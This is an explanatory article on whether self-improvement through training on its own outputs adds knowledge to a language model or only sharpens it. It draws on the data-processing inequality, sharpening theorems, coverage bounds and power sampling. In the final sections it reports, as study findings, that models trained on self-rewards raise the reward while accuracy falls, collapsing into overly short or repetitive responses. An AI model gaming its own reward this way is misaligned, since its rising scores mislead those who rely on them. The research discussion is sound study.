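# The sharpening mechanism: does self-improvement add knowledge to a language model or only concentrate it?

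## How a model could improve without outside feedback

A large language model is a program that takes a prompt, such as a question, and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the response is complete. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then usually train it further on worked examples or on scores for its responses. Self-improvement is another round of this further training in which the model produces both the examples and the scores. No person, answer key or proof checker grades the responses.

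This works at least some of the time, but it is not obvious why. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation called sharpening, in which the extra training moves probability onto responses that the base model (the model before the extra training) already rates highly. If that is right, a model can get better at answering questions without learning anything new, at least in one sense of "learning".

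### Two demonstrations

The earlier of the two recipes starts from majority voting. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method, which samples many chains of reasoning for one question and keeps the most common final answer. It also suggested fine-tuning a model on the results. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, did this with PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. For each training question, they sampled 32 reasoning paths, found the most common answer and trained the model on the paths that reached it. They never consulted the correct answers, and the most common answer was, in their words, "not necessarily a correct answer". On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, training raised accuracy from 56.5% to 73.5% with a single reasoning path and from 74.4% to 82.1%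 with voting.

After training, a single attempt scored 73.5%, about the same as the 74.4% that a vote over dozens of attempts had scored before training. Most of the single-path gain was therefore already available by sampling more answers and voting. The rise in the voted score is harder to explain this way, because training on the votes for one set of questions also improved the votes on a different set. People had written the training questions, so the process still relied on some outside input. When the model generated its own questions from ten real ones, single-path accuracy reached only 66.2%, which is still a good part of the gain.

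*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the model's own scores in place of a vote. The model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 70B, wrote four responses to each prompt and then, under a second prompt containing a marking scheme, gave each response a score out of five. Training pushed the model toward the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest. As judged by GPT-4, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% after training on the human-written starting data to 15.38% after one round of self-scoring and 20.44% after two. However, an outside model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop training. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mostly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

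### The data-processing inequality

The theorem that makes these results puzzling is the data-processing inequality. Suppose that Z depends on X only by way of Y. Then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Let X be the facts about the world, Y the base model, and Z the same model after training on its own outputs. If no other information about the world enters during training, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The trained model therefore has at most as much information about the world as the base model had, even if its outputs were sampled randomly. For example, if a model's training text contained no information about a person's telephone number, the most common answer among ten thousand sampled guesses would have no connection to the real number.

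Copying alone does not improve a model, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. A successor that perfectly reproduces its predecessor's outputs has the same distribution, and one that copies imperfectly drifts in no particular direction. Any improvement therefore has to come from the filter, meaning the vote or the score. But the same model produces the filter, so a rising score may only mean that the model has become more self-consistent.

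What the theorem leaves out is work. It counts information and has no term for the cost of getting at it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure the ciphertext already holds plenty of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is close to useless until somebody does the decrypting. They define a measure that respects this. Let V be the set of prediction methods an observer can actually run, M the message and P the plans:

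$$I_V(M \to P) = H_V(P) - H_V(P \mid M)$$

Each H is the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve, the first without the message and the second with it. The formula equals ordinary mutual information when V contains every possible method, but decrypting the message raises the formula's value when V is limited.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead holds that processing creates no information and only makes existing information more usable, so the inequality is not violated. The second reading seems better, since the inequality is about mutual information, which has not changed.

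*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games from their rules, without any human play. The rules and the training algorithm are short, and by classical measures of information the finished network contains almost nothing beyond them, yet it plays at a superhuman level. AlphaZero is only partly comparable to a self-trained language model, because the rules determined who won each game, while a model that grades its own essays has no such rules to judge them by.

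### Hidden knowledge

So a model can still improve under the theorem, provided it contains something useful that ordinary use does not bring out. Huang, Block and colleagues use an older term for this, "hidden knowledge", and propose looking for it in the gap between a model's ability to score a response and its ability to produce one.

A computer can quickly calculate the probability that a language model assigns to a given response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Finding the most probable response is harder, even though the model's weights determine which one it is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. In the worst case the search is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method always succeeds.

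A model can also score its answers by checking them instead of using their probability, and there is a good deal of evidence that models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, treated this "generation-verification gap" as the main factor in self-improvement, and found that one version of it grows with the amount of computing used in the model's initial training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked how the gap develops during training. They invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. At intervals they asked each model to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was correct. In every model family, the models could check a proposed answer before they could produce the right one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the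 same pattern on real data such as old basketball scores.

Even when checking an answer is easier for a model than producing one, the check can be unreliable. After Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed fact, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct along with the new one.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured hidden knowledge more directly, under a different definition. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct, then compared it with scores based on the model's output probabilities. Across three models, the classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more often, with an average relative advantage of 40%. They also drew 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions all 1,000 were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the classifier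 ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. These results are strong evidence that a model can encode facts it doesn't express, but weaker evidence for self-improvement, because the classifier was trained on answers that others had labelled right or wrong. A method that only filters a model's samples also can't select a right answer that never appears among them.

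### What sharpening means

Huang, Block and colleagues write the base model as π_base, so that π_base(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. A self-reward is any score for a response that comes from the base model alone:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Sharpening is any process that shifts a model's probability toward responses with higher self-reward. At the limit, the sharpened model always gives the top-scoring response:

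$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Their theorems mostly concern the simplest case, maximum-likelihood sharpening, in which the self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response:

$$r_{\text{self}} = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Taking the logarithm turns a product of small numbers into a sum without changing how the responses rank. The same framework covers other self-rewards. One divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which keeps long responses from scoring lower just because they are long. Majority voting scores a response by the total probability of all responses that share its final answer. The marks out of five in the Llama experiment are also a self-reward.

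After self-training, the best sampling temperature for PaLM rose from 0.7 to 1.2. A higher temperature spreads a model's choices more widely. Huang, Gu and colleagues attribute the rise to a more concentrated output distribution, which is what sharpening would produce.

None of these formulas contains a term for truth. The sharpening *mechanism* is the separate, empirical claim that the responses with the highest self-reward also tend to be the best ones, which holds for some tasks and models but not others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives one rival account of why training without outside feedback works. It describes this training as a search for behaviour that is jointly predictable across many prompts, whereas maximum-likelihood sharpening scores each response by itself.

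### One prompt, several winners

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of score. Suppose that a model's response to some question must begin with token A or token B, and that these are all the responses it can give:

| First token | Whole responses | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | four, with probability 0.15 each | the same in all four |
| B (0.4) | one with probability 0.36 | a second answer |
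| | one with probability 0.04 | a third answer |

The four A responses might be four wordings of one solution.

Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability, so each whole response comes up with the probability shown in the table. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it starts with A, since 0.6 is greater than 0.4, and ends on a response with probability 0.15. The most probable whole response has probability 0.36, but greedy decoding ruled it out by choosing A. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response if that response has more than half of the total probability, because each of its tokens is then the most probable at its step. At half or below, there is no such guarantee.

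Best-of-N looks for the top response without searching them all, by drawing N samples and keeping the one with the highest score. With log-probability as the score, it returns the 0.36 response whenever that response is among the draws, which happens 89% of the time with five samples and about 99% with ten. Majority voting over many samples picks A's answer instead, because responses with a total probability of 0.6 give that answer. Under length-normalised scoring, A wins if its responses have more than about 1.86 times as many tokens as the 0.36 response, and otherwise B wins.

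So for a single question, the model has at least two candidates for the answer it is "most confident" in, and the table doesn't show which is correct. If A's answer is correct, full maximum-likelihood sharpening lowers the chance of a correct first try from 60% to zero. If the answer at 0.36 is correct, the same procedure raises that chance from 36% to 100%, while training on the majority vote would have lowered it to zero.

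Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single problem, it is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If the third answer, which has probability 0.04, is the correct one, pass@1 is 4% but pass@50 is 87%. Greedy decoding, voting and log-probability all select a different answer, and a model fully sharpened by any of them would never give the correct one again.

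### Three things "adding knowledge" can mean

"Adding knowledge" can mean giving the trained model information about the world that the base model lacked. The data-processing inequality rules this out for any choice of self-reward, as long as nothing from outside enters the training loop.

Another is newly reachable answers, where the model now solves problems that the base model would not have solved in any practical number of tries. The usual test is pass@k at large k. The number of tries must be practical because a language model normally gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so any answer would eventually appear with enough samples. Answers can become newly reachable without any new information. For example, Gekhman and colleagues found facts in a model's activations that never appeared in 1,000 samples, and training that brought out one of those facts would make it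 newly reachable.

The test needs some care because random guessing also succeeds more often when k is large. Huang, Block and colleagues found that their models almost always produced a correct answer at least once in 50 samples, but some of their tasks were true-or-false or multiple-choice, where 50 random guesses would nearly always include the right answer.

The last meaning is better first-try reliability, or a higher pass@1. PaLM's rise from 56.5% to 73.5% with a single reasoning path is a gain of this kind, though it may also be a gain of another kind. In the example, if the 0.36 response is correct, sharpening toward it nearly triples pass@1 but only raises pass@10 from about 99% to 100%. The improvement would be large for someone who asks the question once, but almost unnoticeable for someone who could already draw ten samples and check them.

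## How sharpening works and what it costs

The most direct way to sharpen a model is to run best-of-N every time someone asks a question, but this multiplies the computation needed for every answer. Self-training does the search once, during training, so that the finished model gives the winning response on its first attempt. Huang, Block and colleagues analyse two self-training algorithms. One uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, and the other uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model to raise a score.

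### Fine-tuning on the likeliest response

SFT-Sharpening starts with n prompts. The base model writes N responses to each prompt, and the algorithm keeps the one with the highest log-probability and discards the rest. It then fine-tunes the model on the n surviving responses, adjusting the weights to make them as probable as possible:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_i^{\text{BoN}} \mid x_i)$$

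Here Π is the set of models that training could produce, and y_i^BoN is the best-of-N response to prompt x_i.

In the earlier example, best-of-10 found the 0.36 response about 99% of the time. A model that learned to imitate best-of-10 perfectly would produce it equally often from a single draw. The runner-up can be arbitrarily close, because a response at 0.36 beats one at 0.35 whenever both are in the batch. The drawback is that the algorithm uses the scores only to pick a winner.

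### Rewarding probability directly

RLHF-Sharpening trains on the scores themselves. The name comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to write responses that people prefer, but here the base model's log-probability replaces the human judgement. The algorithm looks for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

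The first term is the average self-reward of π's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model. D_KL, the KL divergence, is the average of log(π/π_base) over π's responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on some responses than the base model does. β sets the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, the best π would always give the response with the highest self-reward, and with a very large β it would hardly differ from the base model.

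The exact solution multiplies each base probability by exp(r_self/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Since r_self is log π_base, that factor equals π_base raised to the power 1/β, so

$$\pi^{*}_{\beta}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) points out that this is the power distribution, which other researchers had already sampled from to improve a model's reasoning without training.

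With β = 1 the exponent is 2, so one round of training squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, squaring takes the top response from 0.36 to 0.1296, each of the four A responses from 0.15 to 0.0225, and the last response from 0.04 to 0.0016. The six squares add up to 0.2212, so the top response now has probability 0.1296/0.2212, or about 59%.

Halving the sampling temperature squares each token's probability separately, which gives a different result than squaring the probabilities of whole responses. The first token A rises from 60% to 69%, and the 36% response falls to about 30%. Tomihari and Sato prove that the gap between the two methods depends on how spread out the possible continuations are after each token. Squaring whole responses favours B because one response dominates after B, while four equally likely responses follow A. Token-by-token squaring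 does not account for this difference when it sets the probabilities of A and B.

In practice, the algorithm can't add up the probabilities of every possible response, so it trains on pairs. It draws two responses, y and y′, to each prompt and adjusts the model to bring the two sides of this equation as close together as possible:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)} = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)$$

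For example, under the base model, the 0.36 response is 2.4 times as likely as any single A response. With β = 1, the target ratio for training is 2.4², or 5.76. The method is a variant of Direct Preference Optimization, a common way to train models on human choices between two responses.

### A second round

The new model can then serve as the judge and starting point for a second round, which squares the probabilities again and makes them proportional to the fourth power of the original ones.

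| Final answer | Base model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer (four responses) | 60% | 41% | 11% |
| Second answer (the 0.36 response) | 36% | 59% | 89% |
| Third answer | 4% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

Raising probabilities to a power never changes the ranking of whole responses, so the 0.36 response remains the most probable. The ranking of final answers can change, however, because A's answer led only through the combined probability of four separate responses, and each of them becomes less probable relative to the 0.36 response.

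One round already lifts the top response above one half, where greedy decoding is certain to find it, so a developer could stop there.

In the exact calculation, two rounds with β = 1 give the same result as one round with β = 1/3. If the original model had remained the judge, the second round would have reached only the third power, or about 77%. A weaker penalty in the first round could bring out everything a second round does, but the second round can make training easier because the new model produces the top response more often.

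Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, show that a single round of this repeated training can fail when the first model spreads its probability too thinly, but that the first model's influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Their proof assumes that on every prompt and in every round, the top response stays above some minimum probability and keeps a clear lead over the runner-up. They also count a round as successful when the model gives more than half of the probability to its own top response, even if that response is wrong.

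### The cost in samples

Sharpening can be harder than the squaring calculation suggests. Suppose the top response to a prompt has a probability of two in a million, and a million other responses have a probability of one in a million each. Five rounds of exact squaring would raise the top response's probability above 99.9%. But a training set of a few thousand sampled responses would almost certainly not include that response, and without it the algorithm usually could not identify which response to favour.

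For a single prompt, Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N finds the top response y* with probability at least 1 − ρ if

$$N \ge \frac{\log(1/\rho)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{*} \mid x)}$$

For a 95% chance of success, log(1/ρ) is about 3. Nine draws are then enough for a response with probability 0.36, but a response with probability one in a million needs about 3 million draws. At 500 tokens per response, that is 1.5 billion tokens for one prompt.

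The coverage coefficient extends this to a whole collection of prompts by averaging the inverse probability of the top response:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{*}(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the top response has probability 1/2 on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, the coefficient is about 10,000, almost all of it due to that last prompt.

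Huang, Block and colleagues then prove a lower bound for any algorithm that learns about the base model only by sampling responses and reading off their probabilities. For some classes of models, every such algorithm needs at least this many samples:

$$m \gtrsim \frac{C \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^{2}\,(1 + \log(C/\epsilon))}$$

- m is the total number of sampled responses, or n prompts times N responses each.
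- C limits how large the coverage coefficient can be for the models in the class, up to a constant factor.
- |Π| is the number of models in the class. Its logarithm measures how much the algorithm has to learn.
- ε is the share of prompts on which the trained model may still fail, by giving the top response a probability of half or less.
- The sign ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor".

The proof constructs models that are hard to sharpen. On most prompts, these models give one response with certainty. On a small share of prompts, proportional to ε, they have M possible responses, one of which is about twice as likely as each of the others. An algorithm cannot identify that response until it draws it or has ruled out nearly all the others, so it needs on the order of M draws for each hard prompt. Because hard prompts are rare, M can be about as large as C/ε without pushing the average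 coefficient far above C. This accounts for one factor of 1/ε. The other arises because an algorithm that draws the same number of responses to every prompt uses most of them on easy prompts.

SFT-Sharpening comes close to this limit. With enough prompts and draws, it needs

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^{2}}\right)$$

samples. Here δ is the probability that the trained model may still give to responses other than the top one, and ρ is the chance that the whole training run falls short of its target. On all but a share ε of prompts, the trained model then gives the top response a probability of at least 1 − δ. Ten times worse coverage costs ten times as many samples, and halving ε costs four times as many. The two bounds match in their main terms when δ is a fixed number, and any value below 1/2 is enough for greedy decoding. Since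 the lower bound describes the worst case, real models may be easier to sharpen.

A variant of SFT-Sharpening avoids the waste by deciding for each prompt when to stop drawing responses. It continues until the number of draws times the highest response probability so far reaches a threshold, which is about 3 when δ is 0.1. Once it finds the 0.36 response, it can stop at nine draws, but if the most probable response it has found has a probability of one in a thousand, it continues to 3,000. This reduces the factor 1/ε² to 1/ε, and a second lower bound shows that this dependence on ε is the best possible.

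RLHF-Sharpening also needs good coverage when it trains on pairs drawn from the base model. Its bound also requires a margin γ, so the top response must be at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other. If the top two responses have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.29, RLHF-Sharpening would have to raise them to about the 87th power to make the first 19 times as likely as the second, whereas best-of-N only has to draw both responses to pick the more likely one.

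### Exploring beyond the base model's samples

The lower bound accounts for the hardest classes of models, in which the samples already drawn reveal almost nothing about the responses not yet seen. If the probabilities follow a pattern, an algorithm can sometimes infer the top response.

Huang, Block and colleagues show this with a modified version of Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO). In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the current model and one from the base model. It then refits the model to all the pairs collected so far, using the same equation as before. An extra term lowers the probability of the base model's usual responses so that the next model produces different ones.

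The number of samples that XPO needs does not depend on the coverage coefficient:

$$m = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\text{SEC}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\gamma^{2}\,\delta^{2}\,\epsilon^{2}}\right)$$

The tilde hides logarithmic factors. SEC(Π), the sequential extrapolation coefficient, measures roughly how often a model from the class can fit all the earlier responses and still be badly wrong about the next ones. It is small when a few responses reveal a lot about the others. The result also requires a margin, a limit on how improbable any response can be, and a class Π that contains the ideal power distribution. In the worst case, SEC(Π) is as large as the coverage quantity in the bound for training on pairs, and exploration then has no guaranteed advantage.

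Exploration does help with linear softmax models. In these models, each response has d known features, and its log-probability is a weighted sum of them plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The algorithm isn't given the weights, but it could calculate them from d + 1 responses with sufficiently varied features, even if the top response was not among them. In one example, the number of possible responses grows exponentially with d, and no response is more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as any other. The number of samples SFT-Sharpening would need in this example grows exponentially with d, while the number XPO needs grows only polynomially.

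Huang, Block and colleagues call this example "quite stylized", since anyone who knew the weights could sharpen the model by scaling them up. No comparable guarantee exists for a full-size language model. Still, the result shows that self-training can, in principle, take a response that nobody would find in any practical number of samples and make it the model's usual answer, without any new information about the world.

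Exploration helps XPO find the base model's most probable response more efficiently, even when that response is wrong. It adds no outside information, because the reward is still log π_base, which the base model's weights already determine.

### Two obstacles

One obstacle is that finding the most probable response is NP-hard. The proof starts from max-cut, the well-known hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Huang, Block and colleagues construct a model that assigns each point to a group at random, one token at a time, and then writes two more tokens whose probabilities depend on how many links the division cuts. It is easy to sample from this model and to calculate the probability of any one response. But its most probable response describes a best possible division, so a fast method for finding that response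 would also solve max-cut.

The positive results are consistent with this because they assume good coverage or a helpful pattern. With 100 points in the network, no response has a probability above 1 in 2^100, so sampling is infeasible.

Even when the top response is easy to find, the trained model may also be unable to represent the sharpened distribution. The bounds assume that the model class Π contains the target distribution, and Huang, Block and colleagues give a small example with two-token responses where it doesn't. The base model starts with token 1 or token 2, with nearly equal probability. After token 1 the second token could be anything, but after token 2 it is almost always the same. The most probable response therefore starts with token 2 and has a probability of nearly one half. But every model in the class must give tokens 1 and 2 the same probability at the first step, so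 none can raise this response's probability above one half.

A large neural network is far more flexible than the models in this proof, and it is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Best-of-N sampling at inference time avoids the problem because it involves no training.

### Most probable and correct

All of these guarantees concern reaching the base model's most probable response, whether or not that response is correct. A training run could therefore meet every guarantee and still leave the model less accurate.

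In *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, Chen, Huang and colleagues study where coverage comes from. They measure coverage by how often a response drawn from the training data distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than under that distribution. They prove that ordinary next-token training tends to make such gaps rare, even when the standard measure of prediction error remains large. In an experiment with a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while another standard measure, the KL divergence from the data, kept improving.

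Chen and colleagues assume that the training data already contains good responses to the task with reasonable probability, because next-token training is unlikely to provide coverage that the data lacks. They also show that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed, but their best-of-N selects responses using a reward that measures success at the task. The coverage coefficient in the 2024 bounds instead measures how easily sampling finds the response the model itself scores highest, so a model can have good coverage of correct answers and still sharpen toward a wrong one.

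Tomihari and Sato find that the gain in true reward depends on the covariance between true reward and self-reward, which is positive when correct responses tend to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. In the example, the covariance is positive if the 0.36 response is correct, and two rounds of training raise accuracy from 36% to 89%. If A's answer is correct, the covariance is negative, and the same two rounds lower accuracy from 60% to 11%.

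## When a model's confidence is a good guide

Huang, Block and colleagues tested whether a model's most likely responses are also its best by running best-of-50, with log-probability as the score, on seven models. All seven were small or already old in 2024, and four were from Microsoft's Phi family. The six tasks were two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), true-or-false logic puzzles, and college-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

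In all 42 pairs of model and task, the response selected by best-of-50 was correct more often than a single ordinary sample. Greedy decoding is a harder baseline because it already favours likely tokens and needs only one response. Best-of-50 beat it in 24 of the 42 pairs. The largest gain over greedy decoding, 127% for Llama 3.2 3B on physics, started from a low baseline. Greedy decoding scored 14.7% there, which is worse than guessing among four options, and best-of-50 raised the score to about 33%.

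Some of the failures occur because log-probability favours short responses, a bias that length normalisation is meant to correct. If each token has probability 0.9, a 50-token response has a probability of about 0.5%, and a 200-token response has about one chance in 1.4 billion. Selecting by log-probability therefore favours responses that skip the working, which is often needed to get the right answer. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, best-of-50 selection by log-probability lowered accuracy by 11.8% relative to greedy decoding, whereas length-normalised scoring raised it by 1.2%. Length-normalised scoring beat greedy decoding in 32 of the pairs, and majority voting did so in 40. Plain log-probability, the self-reward that most of the theorems assume, was the weakest of the three in practice.

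Huang, Block and colleagues also found that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. But this comparison pools responses to all the questions in a task, and easy questions tend to have short, likely and correct answers. The pattern could therefore appear even if log-probability didn't help choose between two responses to the same question, which is the only choice sharpening makes. The consistent gain over ordinary sampling is better evidence that log-probability helps with that choice.

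They then fine-tuned some of the models on the selected responses. Phi3.5-Mini improved on greedy decoding by a relative 19.2% on MATH and 1.8% on GSM8K. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run. The gain on MATH is about twice the 9.9% gain from best-of-50, which is odd for a model that was only imitating best-of-50. The choice of checkpoint may explain part of the difference. Later experiments also found that training on some questions can change the answers to others.

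### A condition for each question

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, worked out exactly when more sharpening helps on a single question. Let α be the power in the power distribution and P the chance that a response drawn from it is correct. Then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = \mathrm{Cov}(\text{correctness},\, r_{\text{self}}) = P(1-P)(\mu_C - \mu_I)$$

Here μ_C and μ_I are the average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses. A small increase in α raises the probability of each response whose log-probability is above average and lowers the others, in proportion to their distance from the average. Summing these changes over the correct responses gives the covariance.

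Tomihari and Sato had already connected the gain from sharpening to this kind of covariance. The new result makes it clearer that the covariance can change sign as sharpening proceeds, because the averages are taken over the current, already sharpened distribution. Suppose that a correct response has probability 0.30, one wrong response has 0.35, and 35 other wrong responses have 0.01 each. Squaring the probabilities and renormalizing raises accuracy from 30% to 42%, because it nearly eliminates the scattered errors. Almost all the remaining error then comes from the wrong response that was the most likely from the start, and further sharpening lowers accuracy to 35% at the fourth power, 23% at the eighth and 8% at the sixteenth. In the limit, accuracy depends only on whether the most likely correct response is more probable than the most likely wrong one.

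Real questions also differ in which power works best. Xiao and colleagues tried five powers on 20 competition maths questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The model's accuracy on one question was highest at the sixteenth power, while on another it was already perfect at the second. Using the best single power, 2, for every question gave an average accuracy 13 percentage points lower than choosing the best power for each question.

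A developer without the correct answers can't calculate the covariance, so the method uses agreement among responses instead. It raises α when the responses that agree with one another also tend to have high log-probabilities. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this method scored 81.4%, compared with 74.8% for a fixed power of 4. It also ends with a majority vote among its samples, which may account for some of the gain. Agreement is still a self-reward, so it doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes repeatedly.

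### Sampling from the power distribution

The fixed-power result comes from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), which introduced this training-free approach. The model writes a response in blocks of 192 tokens, and after each block the software tries ten revisions. For each revision, it picks a random earlier point and has the model rewrite everything after it. The software then accepts or rejects the new version at random, with odds that depend on how probable the two versions are under the power distribution and how likely the model was to propose each. With enough attempts, the procedure would draw exact samples from the power distribution. At the paper's settings, it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

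They compared it with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, which in this case had trained the model on maths problems with known answers. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
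| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO in mathematics, which the GRPO model was trained on, and beats it in programming. But sampling at low temperature achieves 19 of power sampling's 25-point gain on MATH500 without extra compute. With many tries per problem, power sampling and the base model solve about the same share of MATH500, so the gain is mostly in first-try reliability.

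Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) question whether the power distribution explains the gains from power sampling. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, they show that existing samplers don't reach that distribution with a realistic amount of compute. When probabilities are raised to the fourth power, Karan and Du's procedure behaves almost like hill climbing, which accepts a rewrite if it is more probable and otherwise keeps the current response. Another method, Power-SMC, develops many responses in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. In one run that began with 64 responses, the final ones had only six distinct beginnings among them.

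Talwar and colleagues then built a cruder search that doesn't sample from the power distribution. It generates 16 low-temperature responses in parallel, and every 64 tokens it keeps the four most probable and duplicates them. On MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, this scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. With the instruction-tuned version, both methods scored 76.9%. The results suggest that accuracy depends on finding probable responses and hardly at all on matching the exact power distribution, though this accuracy comparison didn't include Karan and Du's own sampler.

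They also trained models to match the power distribution much more closely. This gave the best scores of any method on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, but on Phi-3.5-mini it did worse than Power-SMC at mathematics. On the Qwen base model, the training collapsed into overly short responses. This was the same bias toward brevity seen in 2024, and the cruder samplers had avoided it only because they never came close to matching the power distribution.

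Milder training, with a power of 1.5, raised pass@k at large k, so the model solved problems that it had rarely solved before. This is still sharpening, because a correct response can be rare and yet more probable than each of the many wrong responses. A small increase in the power then makes it easier to find. Higher powers lowered pass@k again.

### What happens when training continues

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied reinforcement learning that continues for hundreds or thousands of steps on a model's own rewards. Their main theorem concerns majority voting. The ideal update multiplies the probability of every response that reaches the most common answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales. If p_k is that answer's total probability after k updates, its odds grow by the same factor each time:

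$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80% after one update and 92% after two. The theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable. Under these assumptions, the model converges on always giving that answer, while the different ways of reaching it keep their original relative probabilities. The geometric rate of convergence that He and colleagues give applies only to ideal updates. Real training takes smaller steps, and even if each one makes the answer slightly more probable, its probability could stall below 100%.

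If the theorem described the whole of training, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the share of problems for which the base model's majority answer was correct. This would usually be a lasting improvement.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and tested it on three mathematics competitions. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried five self-rewards and tuned four training settings, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

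The self-rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly with majority voting and with self-certainty, which is higher when the model's probabilities for the next token are further from uniform. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short. Rewarding low entropy, meaning low average uncertainty per token, made the model repeat itself, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and lowers the average.

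He and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to the model's starting confidence, which training amplifies whether the model's answer is right or wrong. When they trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, its greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became surer of the answer it already gave.

Starting confidence also affects how long a model can train before it collapses. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed within 40 steps, while a small Qwen model that had already trained on worked solutions remained stable throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He and colleagues propose using the collapse step to choose a base model with little compute. They say this requires no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point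 where fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the correct answers, so identifying that point does require them.

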